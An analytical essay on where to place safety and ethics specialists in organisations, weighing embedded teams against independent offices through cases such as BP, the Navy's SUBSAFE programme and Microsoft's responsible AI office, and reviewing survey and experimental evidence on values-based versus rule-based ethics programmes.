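BP's later record is hard to credit to its new reporting lines, because public outrage, enormous costs and the threat of prosecution arrived at about the same time. Hopkins himself thinks such pressures determine what leaders care about. He also says that companies that come close to ruin do change, until memories fade and people move on. BP might therefore have become safer for several years even without the new reporting lines.

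Monteiro and colleagues partly avoid this selection problem because the unnamed oil company had no disaster on the scale of Macondo. But they chose the company because its safety function was highly decentralised, and they collected examples of the harm this did. Their first example also fits their argument poorly. Two production facilities each lost a backup pump in a safety system. One treated this as a change in risk, analysed it and paid for a temporary replacement supply. The other filled in its forms, decided that nothing had changed, and ran without the backup for almost two months until the regulator shut it down. Both belonged to units with the same reporting lines, so those lines cannot explain why one facility did well and the other badly, though they can explain why nobody at headquarters noticed the difference.

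Monteiro and colleagues concede that decentralised companies can be safe. They argue that such a company is more likely to make a careless decision in some unit at some point. A little arithmetic, again with invented numbers, clarifies what this involves. If each of 20 units has a 2% chance of a careless decision in a given year, the chance that at least one of them makes one is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

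A central office that decides for all 20 units and is just as fallible has only a 2% chance of making a careless decision, but its mistake affects every unit. The expected number of units working under a careless decision is 0.4 either way. Centralising lowers that number only if the central specialists judge risks better than the units do, and they don't always. For example, the deficient procedure for removing bolts came from a technical department above the operating units, which followed it.

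Major accidents are so rare that statistics cannot easily show which structure is safer. Suppose one structure doubles the yearly chance of an accident from 1% to 2%. A study of 20 companies of each kind over ten years would find, on average, two accidents in one group and four in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce. Researchers could count smaller leaks and near misses instead, but a safety office that encourages reporting will probably record more of them.

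Accident cases can show how a warning was blocked. When an investigator can name the engineer who raised a doubt and the manager who rejected it, the case establishes that the conflict of interest can do real damage, though not how often it does. A company with explosive gas on its sites might reasonably set up a separate office on that evidence, but it would be rash to infer that a retailer or a software company of any size would benefit equally.

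### The charge of remoteness

Critics say that people in a separate office do not know the work. Large central functions can also be slow, because decisions pile up with a few senior people. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing RAI Requires a Central Team*, Belona Sonna of AfroLeadership makes a similar objection about AI, saying that sending every project through the same central process becomes a disadvantage when a project is complex. She was on a panel of 12 experts, 11 of whom wanted some mixture of central and local management.

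Monteiro, Hopkins and Frutuoso e Melo (2020) propose placing dedicated safety experts in the operating units but having them report to senior specialists instead of the site's manager, in an independent line that runs to the top of the company. BP's safety managers worked this way. They could hear about a plan on the day someone proposed it, as embedded staff do, but the person who proposed it did not set their pay.

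Staff can also know their own jobs very well without knowing how the work can go wrong. Hopkins makes this point about temporary repairs, which operations staff may not fully understand. The team that approved drilling work without a flare knew its wells but did not do the engineering analysis needed to predict where the gas would go. A specialist who has seen the same repair fail at three other sites may be more useful than a colleague who has spent ten years at this one.

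There have to be enough of these specialists. Only one person in the oil company's corporate safety division did technical work on process safety, and Monteiro and colleagues call the workload impossible. A second group of process safety experts sat elsewhere in the company, and unit staff who disliked one group's advice sometimes asked the other. The experts resorted to meeting informally to keep their answers consistent. Human resources did better in a reorganisation at about the same time. The company made each unit's HR manager answer to headquarters but gave safety managers only a dotted line. In practice, this let safety managers talk to headquarters but left their boss in charge.

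A senior office may learn about projects earlier. Computer Weekly's *The rise (or not) of AI ethics officers* (2025) argues that data protection officers, who often inherit responsibility for AI ethics, are not senior enough to see new projects in time. One executive it interviewed wants the head of AI ethics to report to the chief executive, the risk committee or the board, and to have the power to pause a model. But Frank Buytendijk of the research firm Gartner warns in the same article that managers will hesitate to bring their dilemmas to a committee that can take control of their projects. DeStefano's compliance officers similarly complained that colleagues stopped inviting them to meetings.

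Basing the specialist at the site reduces this difficulty but does not remove it. The staff there know that she reports to someone else, and some will be careful about what they say in front of her. If they do come to trust her, her independent reporting line still protects her pay, but after five years at the site she may see its risks much as they do.

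## Two further views: divide the work, or change power and pay first

A specialist who works at a site but reports to headquarters is a compromise between embedding and separation. Some writers would go further and give different safety tasks to different groups. Others doubt that any of these arrangements achieves much until an organisation changes who can overrule whom and what it rewards.

### Woods's four requirements

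David Woods, a professor at Ohio State University who studies safety in hazardous work, advised the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Congressional staff who were checking NASA's plans for its safety office then asked him how to design one. His answer, in *How to design a safety organization* (2012), was that such an office must be independent, involved, informed and informative.

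An independent office challenges senior managers' assumptions about risk. An involved office takes part in some everyday decisions, such as by owning technical standards or deciding when to waive them. To be informed, its staff must find out how people actually do the work, which may differ from what managers imagine. To be informative, they must turn what they learn into advice about where to spend money and effort.

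Woods admits that these requirements conflict, and independence and involvement are the hardest pair to reconcile. Safety staff who help to grant a waiver will find it awkward to call it reckless later, while those who stay out of such decisions remain free to criticise but gradually lose track of the work. Woods warns that managers who see a safety office as a threat will exclude it from real decisions and keep it busy with irrelevant statistics. Giving the office a say in senior management's decisions does not solve this, and may leave it even further from operations.

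Woods describes the dilemma as "cold water and an empty gun". The office raises doubts that stop a project (the cold water), but has little to offer when its managers ask how to fix the problem within their limits (the empty gun). Like Hopkins, he expects people to listen only for a while after an accident.

He wants the office to have its own funding, and its leaders to be chosen by, and accountable to, people outside the normal chain of command. He also wants it to control enough money to pay for improvements in the units it criticises, such as training in how to respond to anomalies. A project under pressure is likely to cut that training just when it needs it most, so it helps if someone else can pay.

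Woods compares safety to a fishery, where each boat gains by catching a little more until no fish are left. Each manager under pressure similarly uses up a little of the safety margin that everyone depends on. Woods cites the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who found that people could manage fisheries and irrigation through several centres with overlapping authority, and that the usual advice, to put one authority in command, worked badly. The analogy is helpful, but fishermen can see their catch shrinking, while a safety margin may be invisible until it runs out. Woods also gives reasons for his design but does not test it by comparing organisations that meet his requirements with others that don't.

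### How SUBSAFE divides authority

The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, is the best-known working example of divided authority. It began in 1963, after the submarine Thresher sank with 129 people aboard. The *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), made to a congressional committee by the officer in charge of the programme's technical requirements, gives the Navy's account of the loss. The exact cause is unknown, but the Navy believes that a pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room. During Thresher's last stay in a shipyard, inspectors had tested 145 of her roughly 3,000 silver-brazed joints, on the understanding that the tests must not delay the ship. She sailed even though they found 14% of those joints substandard, which suggests about 420 bad joints in the whole submarine.

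SUBSAFE aims only to keep water out of a submarine and to make sure that the submarine can recover if water gets in. Other offices deal with fires, weapons and reactors. The programme gives separate powers to three groups, as Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, explains in *Engineering a Safer World*.

| | What they decide | Main limit on their power |
|---|---|---|
| **Programme managers** | Cost, schedule and which acceptable design to use | They can choose only from designs that the technical authority has approved. |
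| **Technical authority** | Technical standards, acceptable designs and exceptions | The safety office can challenge its compliance with the programme's rules. |
| **Safety and quality office** | Whether the work complied, judged from records and audits | It enforces technical standards that another group sets. |

Suppose a pipe fitting arrives late and a programme manager wants to use a different one. She can't waive the requirement herself, so she has to send a formal request to the technical authority, whose engineers assess the risk and may approve an exception. If they refuse, she has to wait for the right part or find another acceptable design.

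The three groups meet again when a submarine is ready for sea trials. The programme manager presents the evidence to a certifying official, with representatives of the technical authority and the safety office present. According to Sullivan, any of the three can stop the process until someone resolves the problem, and the official must also discuss dissenting opinions before approving. A NASA team that studied the programme in 2002 described its leverage as "no certification, no submarine" (NASA (2002)). A second review follows the trials.

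The safety office was independent of the programme managers but not of everyone who cared about the schedule. When the NASA team visited, the office reported to the same deputy commander as the managers of submarines already in service. In Sullivan's later account, the head of the office's own directorate certified submarines after a major overhaul.

Giving three groups a veto has a cost, which a made-up example can show. Say each group has a 60% chance of noticing a serious flaw and a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a sound submarine. If their judgements are independent of one another, then

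P(someone notices the flaw) = 1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94%

P(someone wrongly objects) = 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

The vetoes catch nearly all serious flaws but delay about one sound submarine in seven. A navy may accept those delays because flooding can kill a whole crew, but a company launching a photo app probably would not. The vetoes also catch fewer flaws if the groups all rely on the same weld record and the record is wrong. SUBSAFE's auditors reduce this risk by inspecting a sample of the installed equipment as well as the paperwork.

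### The evidence from SUBSAFE's record

Sullivan counted 16 submarines that the Navy lost outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. From then until he testified in 2003, it lost one, the Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard and did not have SUBSAFE certification. Leveson reports that no certified submarine had sunk in nearly fifty years of the programme. In 2005 the San Francisco hit an underwater mountain at speed and one crew member died, but the hull did not flood and the submarine returned to port under its own power.

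This comparison makes the programme look better than it should, because losses had already become rarer. Leveson lists 15 losses rather than 16, and 12 of them happened by 1944. Only three came in the 19 years from 1945 to 1963. At that later rate, the Navy would have expected to lose

(3 / 19) × 40 ≈ 6.3

submarines in the 40 years before Sullivan's testimony. If losses occur at random at a steady rate, the chance of losing no more than one is about 1%. But Thresher's loss is the reason the programme started when it did, so counting her in the "before" period is a little unfair. Without her the expected number is 4.4, and the chance rises to about 6%. Neither calculation allows for changes in the size of the fleet or for general improvements in engineering.

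Luck therefore probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, but it's hard to know how much of it came from dividing authority. The Navy also changed valves, emergency systems, inspections and record-keeping after 1963. And the safety office became an independent organisation only in September 1985. By then the programme had run for 22 years without losing a certified submarine.

The events around 1985 are better evidence for an independent office. Audits by the new office and a review by senior engineers found that past success had made people complacent and that they had begun to treat standards as goals. Before 1986 auditors examined only individual ships. Afterwards they also audited shipyards and headquarters, and about 80% of each team came from other SUBSAFE sites. These auditors knew the work because they did it themselves, but they did not report to the managers of the site they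 were checking. This partly achieves the combination of involvement and independence that Woods recommends.

The submarine Scorpion shows how the programme could fail. Under Cold War pressure, the Chief of Naval Operations had allowed it a shorter overhaul and deferred its SUBSAFE inspections. Leveson thinks the submarine was most likely lost because a torpedo exploded inside it, which the inspections would probably not have prevented. Still, separate authorities could not protect a submarine that the Navy's top officer had excused from their checks. Leveson writes that the structure works only because top management supports it when programme managers complain.

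Most of what outsiders know about SUBSAFE comes from people with reason to admire it. Sullivan helped run it, Leveson thanks naval insiders for much of her information, and the Navy reviewed NASA's text and suggested wording to clarify it.

The same navy has also taken almost the opposite approach in Naval Reactors, which is responsible for its nuclear propulsion. According to NASA's *NNBE Progress Report 2* (2003), Naval Reactors has made safety so much a part of ordinary work that it doesn't need a separate safety office. In a statement carried by SpaceRef, a speaker recalls startling an audience by saying he planned to put them out of their jobs, because he thought a good organisation shouldn't need specialists to make line managers do the right thing.

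Naval Reactors does not leave safety to whoever runs a project, even though its example seems to favour embedding. Critical decisions need the agreement of all the relevant technical managers as well as the programme manager, and staff can reach the director quickly. Teams from headquarters also audit its sites. Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE put their safety staff in different places, but neither lets a manager with a deadline settle a serious technical question alone.

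### Microsoft's central office

Companies usually divide the work through a hub-and-spoke arrangement. At Microsoft, the hub is the Office of Responsible AI, which sets company-wide rules for developing and using AI. A board committee oversees responsible AI, and a Responsible AI Council, led by president Brad Smith and chief technology officer Kevin Scott, brings together leaders from research, policy and engineering.

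Microsoft also had an Ethics and Society team inside its AI organisation. In March 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that the company had laid off the whole team as part of 10,000 job cuts. The team had about 30 members in 2020, but a reorganisation in October 2022 cut it to about seven. Former members told Platformer that product staff would read the central office's principles and not know how to apply them, and that the team's job had been to show them. Microsoft kept the central office and said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI there and in its product teams over several years.

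The closure illustrates a weakness of embedding, since the organisation that the team advised could also close it. It also supports the view that power and rewards matter more. According to Platformer, an executive had told the team at the time of the reorganisation that Scott and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. Scott also helped to lead the council responsible for AI policy. Someone with both roles can settle a dispute between safety and speed immediately, but isn't independent of either side.

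The central process has since become very large. Its purpose is to verify, before release, that teams have dealt with the risks, according to the web edition of Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report*. The *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) reports that in the year to June 2026 the company supported more than 450 reviews of "Sensitive Uses" and reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release. Over 30% of the Sensitive Uses cases involved AI agents, which carry out tasks with some autonomy. Microsoft has also rewritten its internal standard to make the requirements easier to adapt to new kinds of system.

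The spokes are still there in another form. Members of Microsoft's internal responsible AI community who build custom systems for customers submitted about 30% of the Sensitive Uses cases. This is a good sign, because it shows that people close to the work were sending cases to the hub. But nearly 2,500 product reviews a year is about ten every working day, so the hub must rely heavily on what teams tell it and on automated tests. The totals also don't show how often a review delayed a launch or changed a product, so a company that approved everything could report the same number of reviews as one with a strict process.

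### A charter for fifty businesses

A hub's job is harder when its spokes are nearly separate companies. Researchers from Stanford University and the luxury goods group LVMH studied this problem in a multinational with more than 50 business units. Each unit had its own data systems and could decide for itself how to develop and use AI. The multinational had issued a charter on explainability, fairness and privacy that formally applied to every unit, but it was still developing central checks on whether they followed it.

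Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations*, describe an assessment planned to run from June 2024 to May 2025. They examined algorithms in batches, giving priority to those that were widely used or risky, such as systems for recommending products and forecasting sales. They judged each one on nine dimensions, including privacy, reliability and accountability. At first they interviewed staff, but midway through they began asking for written answers and following up with interviews. They also read internal documents.

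They found four patterns:

- Units adopted the group's guidance to very different degrees. Much of it was only advisory, and its influence depended on personal relationships and local enthusiasts.
- Technical teams had tools for testing fairness and explaining models, but often could not tell which measures mattered for a particular system.
- Practices differed between regions and between functions such as marketing and forecasting, partly because laws and expectations differed.
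- Responsibility for risks was scattered. There was often no single route for reporting a high-risk project, and units did not reliably share what they had learned from past problems.

The study is useful but limited. The researchers had no direct access to code or data and did not test how the models performed. The company chose which systems they examined, and five of the nine authors worked for LVMH. The researchers presented the assessment as a learning exercise because people become defensive when they expect an audit. That probably made staff more candid, but it also meant nobody independently verified much of what they said.

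Jafari Meimandi and colleagues propose minimum standards for the whole group, which local units would be responsible for applying, with tools and advice from a central team. They advise companies to "prioritize visibility over control". Under SUBSAFE, by contrast, the centre can refuse a certificate. The researchers' advice may suit a group whose units sell different products under different laws. A central team also needs to know which systems exist before it can control them. But visibility would not have helped with Thresher's joints, because inspectors had already found that many were bad. The researchers have not yet shown that their framework reduces harm.

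### Programmes that change nothing

The charter might have had little effect wherever the group put its specialists. Sociologists call a formal programme or office "decoupled" when it does not affect everyday decisions. An embedded adviser is decoupled if her team ignores her comments, and so is a separate office if nobody reads its reports.

Gary Weaver, Linda Treviño and Philip Cochran applied this idea to ethics programmes in *Integrated and Decoupled Corporate Social Performance* (1999), using a survey of large American companies. A code of conduct is easy to decouple because a company can print one without changing anything else, but ethics is harder to keep apart from ordinary work if it also counts in managers' appraisals. The researchers found that outside pressure was associated with the practices that are easy to decouple, while commitment from top managers was associated with both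 kinds. A survey like this cannot prove causation, but it gives some reason to doubt that a regulator can produce an effective ethics office just by requiring one.

In a harsher critique, *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the law professor Kimberly Krawiec argued that compliance programmes may largely be window dressing that wins companies legitimacy and lighter penalties. American law offers lighter penalties to companies with an "effective" programme, which makes sense only if such programmes reduce misconduct. Krawiec found little evidence that they do. If she is right, the law deters misconduct too weakly and encourages companies to waste money on them.

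The incentive is easy to see with invented numbers. A cosmetic programme costs $1 million a year and reduces a company's expected penalties by $3 million. A serious one costs $6 million, including lost sales, and earns the same $3 million reduction because courts can't tell the two apart. A company that cares only about money will choose the serious programme only if the misconduct it prevents would have cost the company more than

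$6 million − $1 million = $5 million

The company counts harm to customers or the public in this calculation only if it has to pay for it. Moving the compliance officer to a separate office does not change the calculation, but larger penalties would, and so would courts that were better at recognising a serious compliance programme.

Krawiec's evidence does not show that serious programmes fail. If a fifth of companies had a programme that halved misconduct and the rest had one that did nothing, a study of all the programmes would find an average reduction of 10%, which would be hard to distinguish from no effect.

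If programmes can so easily be empty, an organisation should change pay and power first. A manager who receives a large bonus for launching on time has the same reason to resist a warning whether it comes from an embedded team or a separate compliance office. The organisation could withhold that bonus if she skips a required test, or make her unit bear more of the cost of later failures. It could also give someone the authority to stop the launch.

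### Reporting lines as power

The best reply is that a reporting line is itself a form of power. When BP moved its safety managers into a separate line, it reduced business unit heads' control over those managers' careers. Woods's demand for separate funding and leadership is also a demand for power. Placement probably does matter less than authority and pay if it means only where someone's desk is or what their office is called, but it cannot be fully separated from them if it means the reporting line.

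A reporting line can protect the specialist who gives a warning, but it doesn't by itself give her any authority over the project or change the project manager's bonus. SUBSAFE goes further because a programme manager needs other people's agreement before she can do what she wants.

People also disagree about what to change first. Reporting lines are attractive because an organisation can redraw them in a week, while executives' priorities may take years to change. But the same executives can redraw them again the following year. Woods recognises that he was asking leaders to authorise and fund a group to question their own decisions. Someone powerful has to want such a group before it can exist, and the Navy wanted one after 129 people had died. This favours starting with power, but it also suggests using the period after an accident to create separate funding and vetoes that will be harder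 to remove once people have forgotten the accident.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement between the four views depends on how people behave. Supporters of embedding assume that staff inside a team notice problems others miss, and still report enough of them when their own manager would rather not hear. Supporters of a separate office assume that its staff will learn about problems in time, and that engineers and managers won't become much more careless once somebody else has the job of checking.

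How well a divided system works depends on whether people use their authority to stop work when stopping is expensive, whether their superiors support them, and how much information gets lost between the groups. Those who would change power and pay first expect a new reporting line to make little difference if executives' incentives stay the same.

A separate factual question is whether people behave better under a compliance-based or an integrity-based programme.

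## Do employees behave better under values-based or rule-based programmes?

Researchers have mostly studied this question by surveying employees about their company's ethics programme and their colleagues' behaviour. The two best-known surveys appeared in 1999, five years after Paine's article. The results of both favoured integrity-based programmes, which survey researchers call "values-oriented". Researchers who looked at other things, such as whether a company enforces its code of conduct, have found more evidence in favour of rules.

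### Two surveys from 1999

Treviño, Weaver and colleagues (1999), in *Managing ethics and legal compliance*, surveyed employees at six large American companies to find out what helps and what hurts in an ethics programme. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen summarised what appears to be the same survey, and Workforce's *How Your Ethics Programs Are Perceived* (1999) gives the sample as more than 2,800 people. Employees described how they saw their company's programme and answered questions on seven outcomes: how much misconduct they observed, how aware they were of ethical issues, whether they sought advice, whether they would take bad news to managers, whether they would report violations, whether the programme improved decisions, and how committed they felt to the company.

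The values-oriented approach worked best. Scott Killingsworth, a lawyer who reviewed this research in *Modeling the Message* (2012), writes that the approach improved the whole range of outcomes, and that the benefits were substantial as well as statistically significant.

Company culture mattered more than the type of programme. Treviño and her colleagues also measured nine features of culture, including leaders' commitment to ethics, fair treatment of employees and open discussion of ethical issues. All nine were associated with better results on all seven outcomes. Misconduct was less common where employees thought the company treated people fairly, and fairness was linked even more strongly to employees reporting problems. Paying staff the overtime they are owed may therefore do more good than rewriting the ethics training.

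In *Compliance and Values Oriented Ethics Programs* (1999), Weaver and Treviño studied one large financial services company. They treated the two orientations as separate, so an employee could see the programme as strong on both. A stronger perceived values orientation was associated with seven outcomes, and a stronger perceived compliance orientation with four of those seven. The values orientation also made the larger unique contribution, explaining more of the differences between employees once the researchers had allowed for the compliance orientation.

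Seven against four is a count of outcomes and not the size of an effect. In a survey of 2,800 people, a correlation of about

1.96 / √2,800 ≈ 0.04

is enough to pass the usual test of statistical significance, although it would account for less than 0.2% of the variation in people's answers. The real links may have been much stronger, but the count doesn't show how much misconduct a change of programme would prevent. It does suggest that rules were not useless.

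The two orientations also worked together on one outcome, employees' willingness to report misconduct. Researchers usually test for this with an equation such as

willingness = a + bV + cC + dVC

where V is how strongly an employee thinks the programme is about values and C is how strongly she thinks it is about compliance. One more point of C then changes her willingness by c + dV. With invented values of c = 0 and d = 0.1, an extra point of compliance adds 0.1 for someone who rates the company's values at 1, and 0.5 for someone who rates them at 5. The same telephone line for reporting misconduct would do much more good in a company whose employees believe it wants to know.

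Weaver (2014), in *Encouraging ethics in organizations*, interprets the research to mean that a supportive, values-oriented programme can make rules and monitoring more effective, and that the two orientations are compatible up to a point. For example, a company that says it values respect may have to dismiss a manager who bullies people, because otherwise nobody will believe it.

### Programmes that seem to protect the bosses

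Treviño and her colleagues also report in their abstract that the most damaging factors were a programme that employees believed existed only to protect top management from blame, and a culture of unquestioning obedience and self-interest.

Andersen's summary went further and claimed that such a programme can lead to more unethical conduct than having no programme at all. The survey provided little basis for this claim, because all six companies had programmes. It could only compare employees who trusted their programme with employees who didn't. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since an employee who has watched executives escape punishment for misconduct has good reason to think that the programme protects executives.

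The suspicion is plausible. Soltes (2018) explains in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corporate Compliance Programs* that American sentencing guidelines can reduce a company's fine by up to 95% if it has an effective programme. Employees who know this may reasonably ask whether the annual ethics course is for their benefit or the company's.

Andersen also stood to gain if companies believed that employees' perceptions decide whether a programme succeeds, because it sold a questionnaire for employees. Relias Media's *Ethics can play key role in work site pressure* describes the product, Intrasight, which put about 100 questions to a sample of a client's employees. Andersen compared the answers with those from other companies, and its consultants then recommended changes. This commercial interest is a reason to treat Andersen's stronger claim with caution, but it doesn't make the finding wrong,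 and Treviño and her colleagues published theirs in an academic journal.

### What the surveys cannot show

In both surveys, the same employees reported the supposed cause and the supposed effect. Someone who likes her employer will probably give generous answers about its ethics programme and about her colleagues' behaviour, and someone who has just missed a promotion may be harsh about both. Suppose each answer has a correlation of 0.6 with a person's general liking for the company, and nothing else connects them. The two answers will still correlate with each other at

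0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36

even if the programme has no effect on conduct. It is a little suspicious that nine features of culture and seven outcomes produced 63 links, all of them favourable. Nine separate influences would be unlikely to work so uniformly, though a general opinion of the company easily could.

The survey findings are more credible because employees who saw their programme as values-oriented reported seeing less misconduct even though they were more alert to ethical issues. Greater alertness should lead people to notice more misconduct.

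A company's existing ethics may also influence both the type of programme it adopts and how its employees behave. In *Corporate ethics programs as control systems* (1999), Weaver, Treviño and Cochran asked why companies' programmes differ. Outside pressures had more influence on how much a programme covered, while managers' commitment to ethics had more influence on whether it relied on values or compliance. Committed managers probably also affect conduct in other ways, such as by refusing to promote a salesman who lies.

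Here is how misleading that could be, with invented figures. Of 100 companies, 50 have committed managers and 10% of their employees see misconduct in a year. In the other 50, the figure is 30%. The type of programme makes no difference to anyone's behaviour, but 40 of the committed companies choose a values-based programme, and only 10 of the others do. The average shares of employees who see misconduct are then

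values-based: (40 × 10% + 10 × 30%) / 50 = 14%

rule-based: (10 × 10% + 40 × 30%) / 50 = 26%

A researcher who compared the averages would conclude that values-based programmes nearly halve misconduct, although they do nothing.

Studying one company avoids this problem, but everyone at the financial services company worked under the same corporate programme, so Weaver and Treviño were comparing employees' perceptions of one programme rather than different programmes. Those perceptions may have differed because supervisors treated the programme differently, or because some people are more trusting. The other survey did cover different programmes, but it had only six to compare, however many employees responded.

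### Codes, enforcement and the parts of a programme

Companies can more easily observe whether they enforce their rules than what employees think the rules are for. *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010), a meta-analysis, statistically pooled more than 30 years of research on the causes of unethical decisions at work. It treated having a code of conduct and enforcing it separately.

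Enforcement seems to matter most. Weaver says that a code on its own has little if any influence on behaviour, and CIPD, the British professional body for human resources, concludes from a review of the evidence that codes do little unless companies actively enforce them. *Good apples in good barrels* reports that meta-analytic findings link strong enforcement to less unethical behaviour, though from a limited number of studies. Its own main finding is that conscientious people respond more to enforcement than others do. The people who respond most may therefore be those who needed it least, which is hard to reconcile with the view that punishment exists mainly to restrain bad employees.

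Kish-Gephart and her colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that several of the causes they examined were better predictors of what people did than of what they intended to do. They suggest that some unethical acts come from impulse rather than calculation. An employee who signs a false record because everyone is waiting for it has not worked out her chance of getting caught, so she might not have thought about a heavier penalty or a statement of values. A form that is difficult to sign falsely would help even if she thought of neither.

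Muel Kaptein, a Dutch researcher on business ethics, studied nine components of ethics programmes in 2015, using answers from 5,065 employees of US companies. Employees saw less unethical behaviour in organisations with more of these components. The link was strongest for accountability policies, which make people answer for their conduct. He found no link for screening job applicants.

Kaptein recommended adopting a code first, then training and communication, accountability policies, monitoring and auditing, and procedures for investigating and correcting misconduct. All five were directly linked to less unethical behaviour in his survey. He placed an ethics office, a reporting line for employees and incentive policies after these because their links were only indirect. But the survey did not follow companies as they added these components, so it is weak evidence about the best order. A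 company with only a code might benefit more from an ethics officer than from a training course, particularly if nobody else would write the course.

Three of Kaptein's five leading components (accountability, monitoring and investigation) belong to a compliance-based programme. This need not contradict the 1999 surveys, because Kaptein counted what programmes contained, while Treviño and Weaver asked employees what they thought the programmes were for. A hospital that audits every prescription and disciplines doctors who falsify them would score highly on both measures if its staff saw this as proof that it cares about patients. The evidence fits the idea that companies need rules and enforcement, and that these work better when employees trust the motives behind them.

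Comparing programmes with companies' legal records is a tougher test, because those records don't depend on employees' opinions. Marie McKendall, Beverly DeMarr and Catherine Jones-Rikkers did this in 2002 to test the sentencing guidelines' assumption that ethics programmes reduce lawbreaking. Soltes cites their analysis as suggesting that many programmes are window dressing.

Legal records are flawed too, because they include only the violations that someone detected. Suppose a programme cuts a company's violations from 10 a year to 8, but raises the share detected from 20% to 30% because employees now report them. Recorded violations would rise from 2 a year to 2.4, and a successful programme would appear to have failed. McKendall and her colleagues' result is still a useful warning, because if programmes had effects as large as some surveys imply, one would expect at least some sign of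 them in the legal record.

### Experiments with messages and penalties

Experiments can separate cause from effect, although most are small and quite unlike an actual ethics programme. In one that Killingsworth describes, business students played corporate managers and did a series of office tasks. Half read a memo in which the chief executive praised a culture of doing what it takes to compete, and half read one that praised doing what is right. Later they filed an insurance claim, which they could inflate with the dubious material available to them.

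Very few of the students who doubted that business is moral inflated the claim, whichever memo they read. But students who strongly believed that business is inherently moral, and who read the competitive memo, were 33 times as likely to inflate it as the average participant. That average includes the group itself, so the group could have 33 times the average rate only if it made up less than about 3% of participants (1/33). The figure must therefore describe either a handful of students or a statistical model's estimate for an extreme case. It supports the modest conclusion that a message from leaders can affect a decision it doesn't mention. The experiment didn't compare values with rules, because neither memo threatened punishment.

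In a field experiment, several day-care centres began to charge parents a small fine for collecting their children late, and lateness nearly doubled. Parents apparently came to see the fine as the price of a service. This agrees with Tenbrunsel and Messick's laboratory finding that weak penalties are worse than none. The experiment provides little evidence about strong penalties, such as losing one's job.

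Research by Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel on reporting suggests where each approach might be most useful. When a violation offended people's sense of right and wrong, many were willing to report it and incentives made very little difference, but incentives mattered a good deal for other violations. An engineer may not need a reward to report a colleague she sees stealing from a customer, but she might need a rule, and someone who enforces it, before she reports that he filed an inspection record two days late. Much safety work consists of duties that, like filing that record on time, seem trivial until an accident happens.

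Killingsworth puts more weight on values. He relies partly on two large workplace studies by the psychologist Tom Tyler and colleagues, who attributed over 80% of compliance to employees' sense of right and wrong and their belief in the employer's legitimate authority. Fear of punishment and hope of reward accounted for less than 20%. But people who work under the same disciplinary rules face similar penalties, so penalties cannot explain much of the difference between them. Those penalties may still improve everyone's compliance, just as a uniform speeding fine may slow all drivers without explaining why some drive faster than others.

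### Surveys by the ethics industry

Organisations that sell ethics advice or promote ethics programmes also run surveys, and the definitions they use need a close look. The Ethics Research Center's *The State of Ethics in Large Companies* (2015) lists, among the signs of an effective programme, employees' willingness to seek advice and the company's refusal to reward questionable practices that produce good results. A company that refuses to reward questionable practices will naturally have fewer of them, so finding less misconduct at companies with an "effective" programme, on this definition, would be close to circular.

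The Ethics Resource Center, which published earlier rounds of the survey series, has also advocated for such programmes. In a 2012 report, it called for "more effective promotion and recognition" of them.

KPMG, an accounting firm that advises companies on compliance, compared employers whose programmes met all nine of its requirements with all other employers. Employees in the first group were more than twice as likely to think well of their leaders' ethics, and saw less misconduct. This is less powerful evidence that programmes change attitudes than Killingsworth claims, because KPMG grouped companies that met eight requirements with companies that met none.

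The Corporate Executive Board, which sold research to companies, reached a different conclusion from KPMG about formal controls. It tested 45 possible predictors of misconduct and kept five, of which fear of retaliation was by far the most important. Differences in compliance controls did not seem to matter much. With 45 candidates and the usual 5% threshold, about two would pass by chance alone (45 × 0.05 ≈ 2.3), so readers would need to know how the researchers checked the five they kept. The study was proprietary, and the public summary is not enough to settle the disagreement with KPMG.

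Ethical Systems' *Compliance & Ethics Programs* cites industry research of this kind as evidence that programmes are at least somewhat successful. It also raises the possibility that too much attention to compliance might crowd out ethics, but does not settle the question.

Companies rarely have good evidence of whether their own programmes work. Soltes cites a survey of compliance officers in which 70% of firms tried to measure what their programme achieved, and only half of those, or about 35% of all firms, were reasonably confident that they did it properly. Many firms judge training by the share of employees who finish it, which Soltes compares to judging a teacher by how many students hand in their exam.

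Garrett and Mitchell, in *Testing Compliance*, use the term "hope-based compliance" for the way insiders and outsiders generally judge a company's compliance by its spending, its intentions and whether it follows accepted practice. Langevoort, in *Cultures of Compliance*, likewise thinks common practices spread more through pressure to conform than through hard evidence that they work.

Recent writing has added more arguments than measurements. Stucke, in *In Search of Effective Ethics & Compliance Programs*, observed that corporate crime was still pervasive more than twenty years after the sentencing guidelines began to reward programmes, and argued for an approach based on ethics instead of outside incentives. Martinez (2026), in *Purpose-Driven Compliance*, argues that companies should design programmes around their own purpose, the risks of pursuing it and their ethical standards, because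 companies, unlike enforcement authorities, need not accept imperfect compliance. Either proposal may be sensible, but neither author reports a trial comparing it with an ordinary rule-based programme.

### Implications for embedding

The surveys give some indirect support for embedding. Employees who saw a programme as values-oriented were more willing to ask for advice and to bring managers bad news, and an embedded adviser needs employees to do both. Weaver also describes a company that asked leaders in several departments to set an example of its values, rather than making one department, such as legal or human resources, responsible for them. The company also closed its executives' separate dining rooms to show it was serious about respect.

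But those leaders were managers, not ethics specialists, so the example fits Paine's argument better than the case for embedded staff. The 1999 surveys also did not record whom a programme's staff reported to, so they cannot show whether embedding helps. Kaptein's result for ethics offices doesn't help much either, because it concerns whether a company had an ethics office or officer. The link was also indirect, as one would expect if officers improve behaviour by organising training and investigations.

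The finding about protecting top management could count against either separate compliance offices or embedded teams. Employees may suspect that a separate office exists to defend the chief executive and lawyers it is close to, or that an embedded adviser who works for their manager will defend that manager. Nobody has shown which suspicion is more common.

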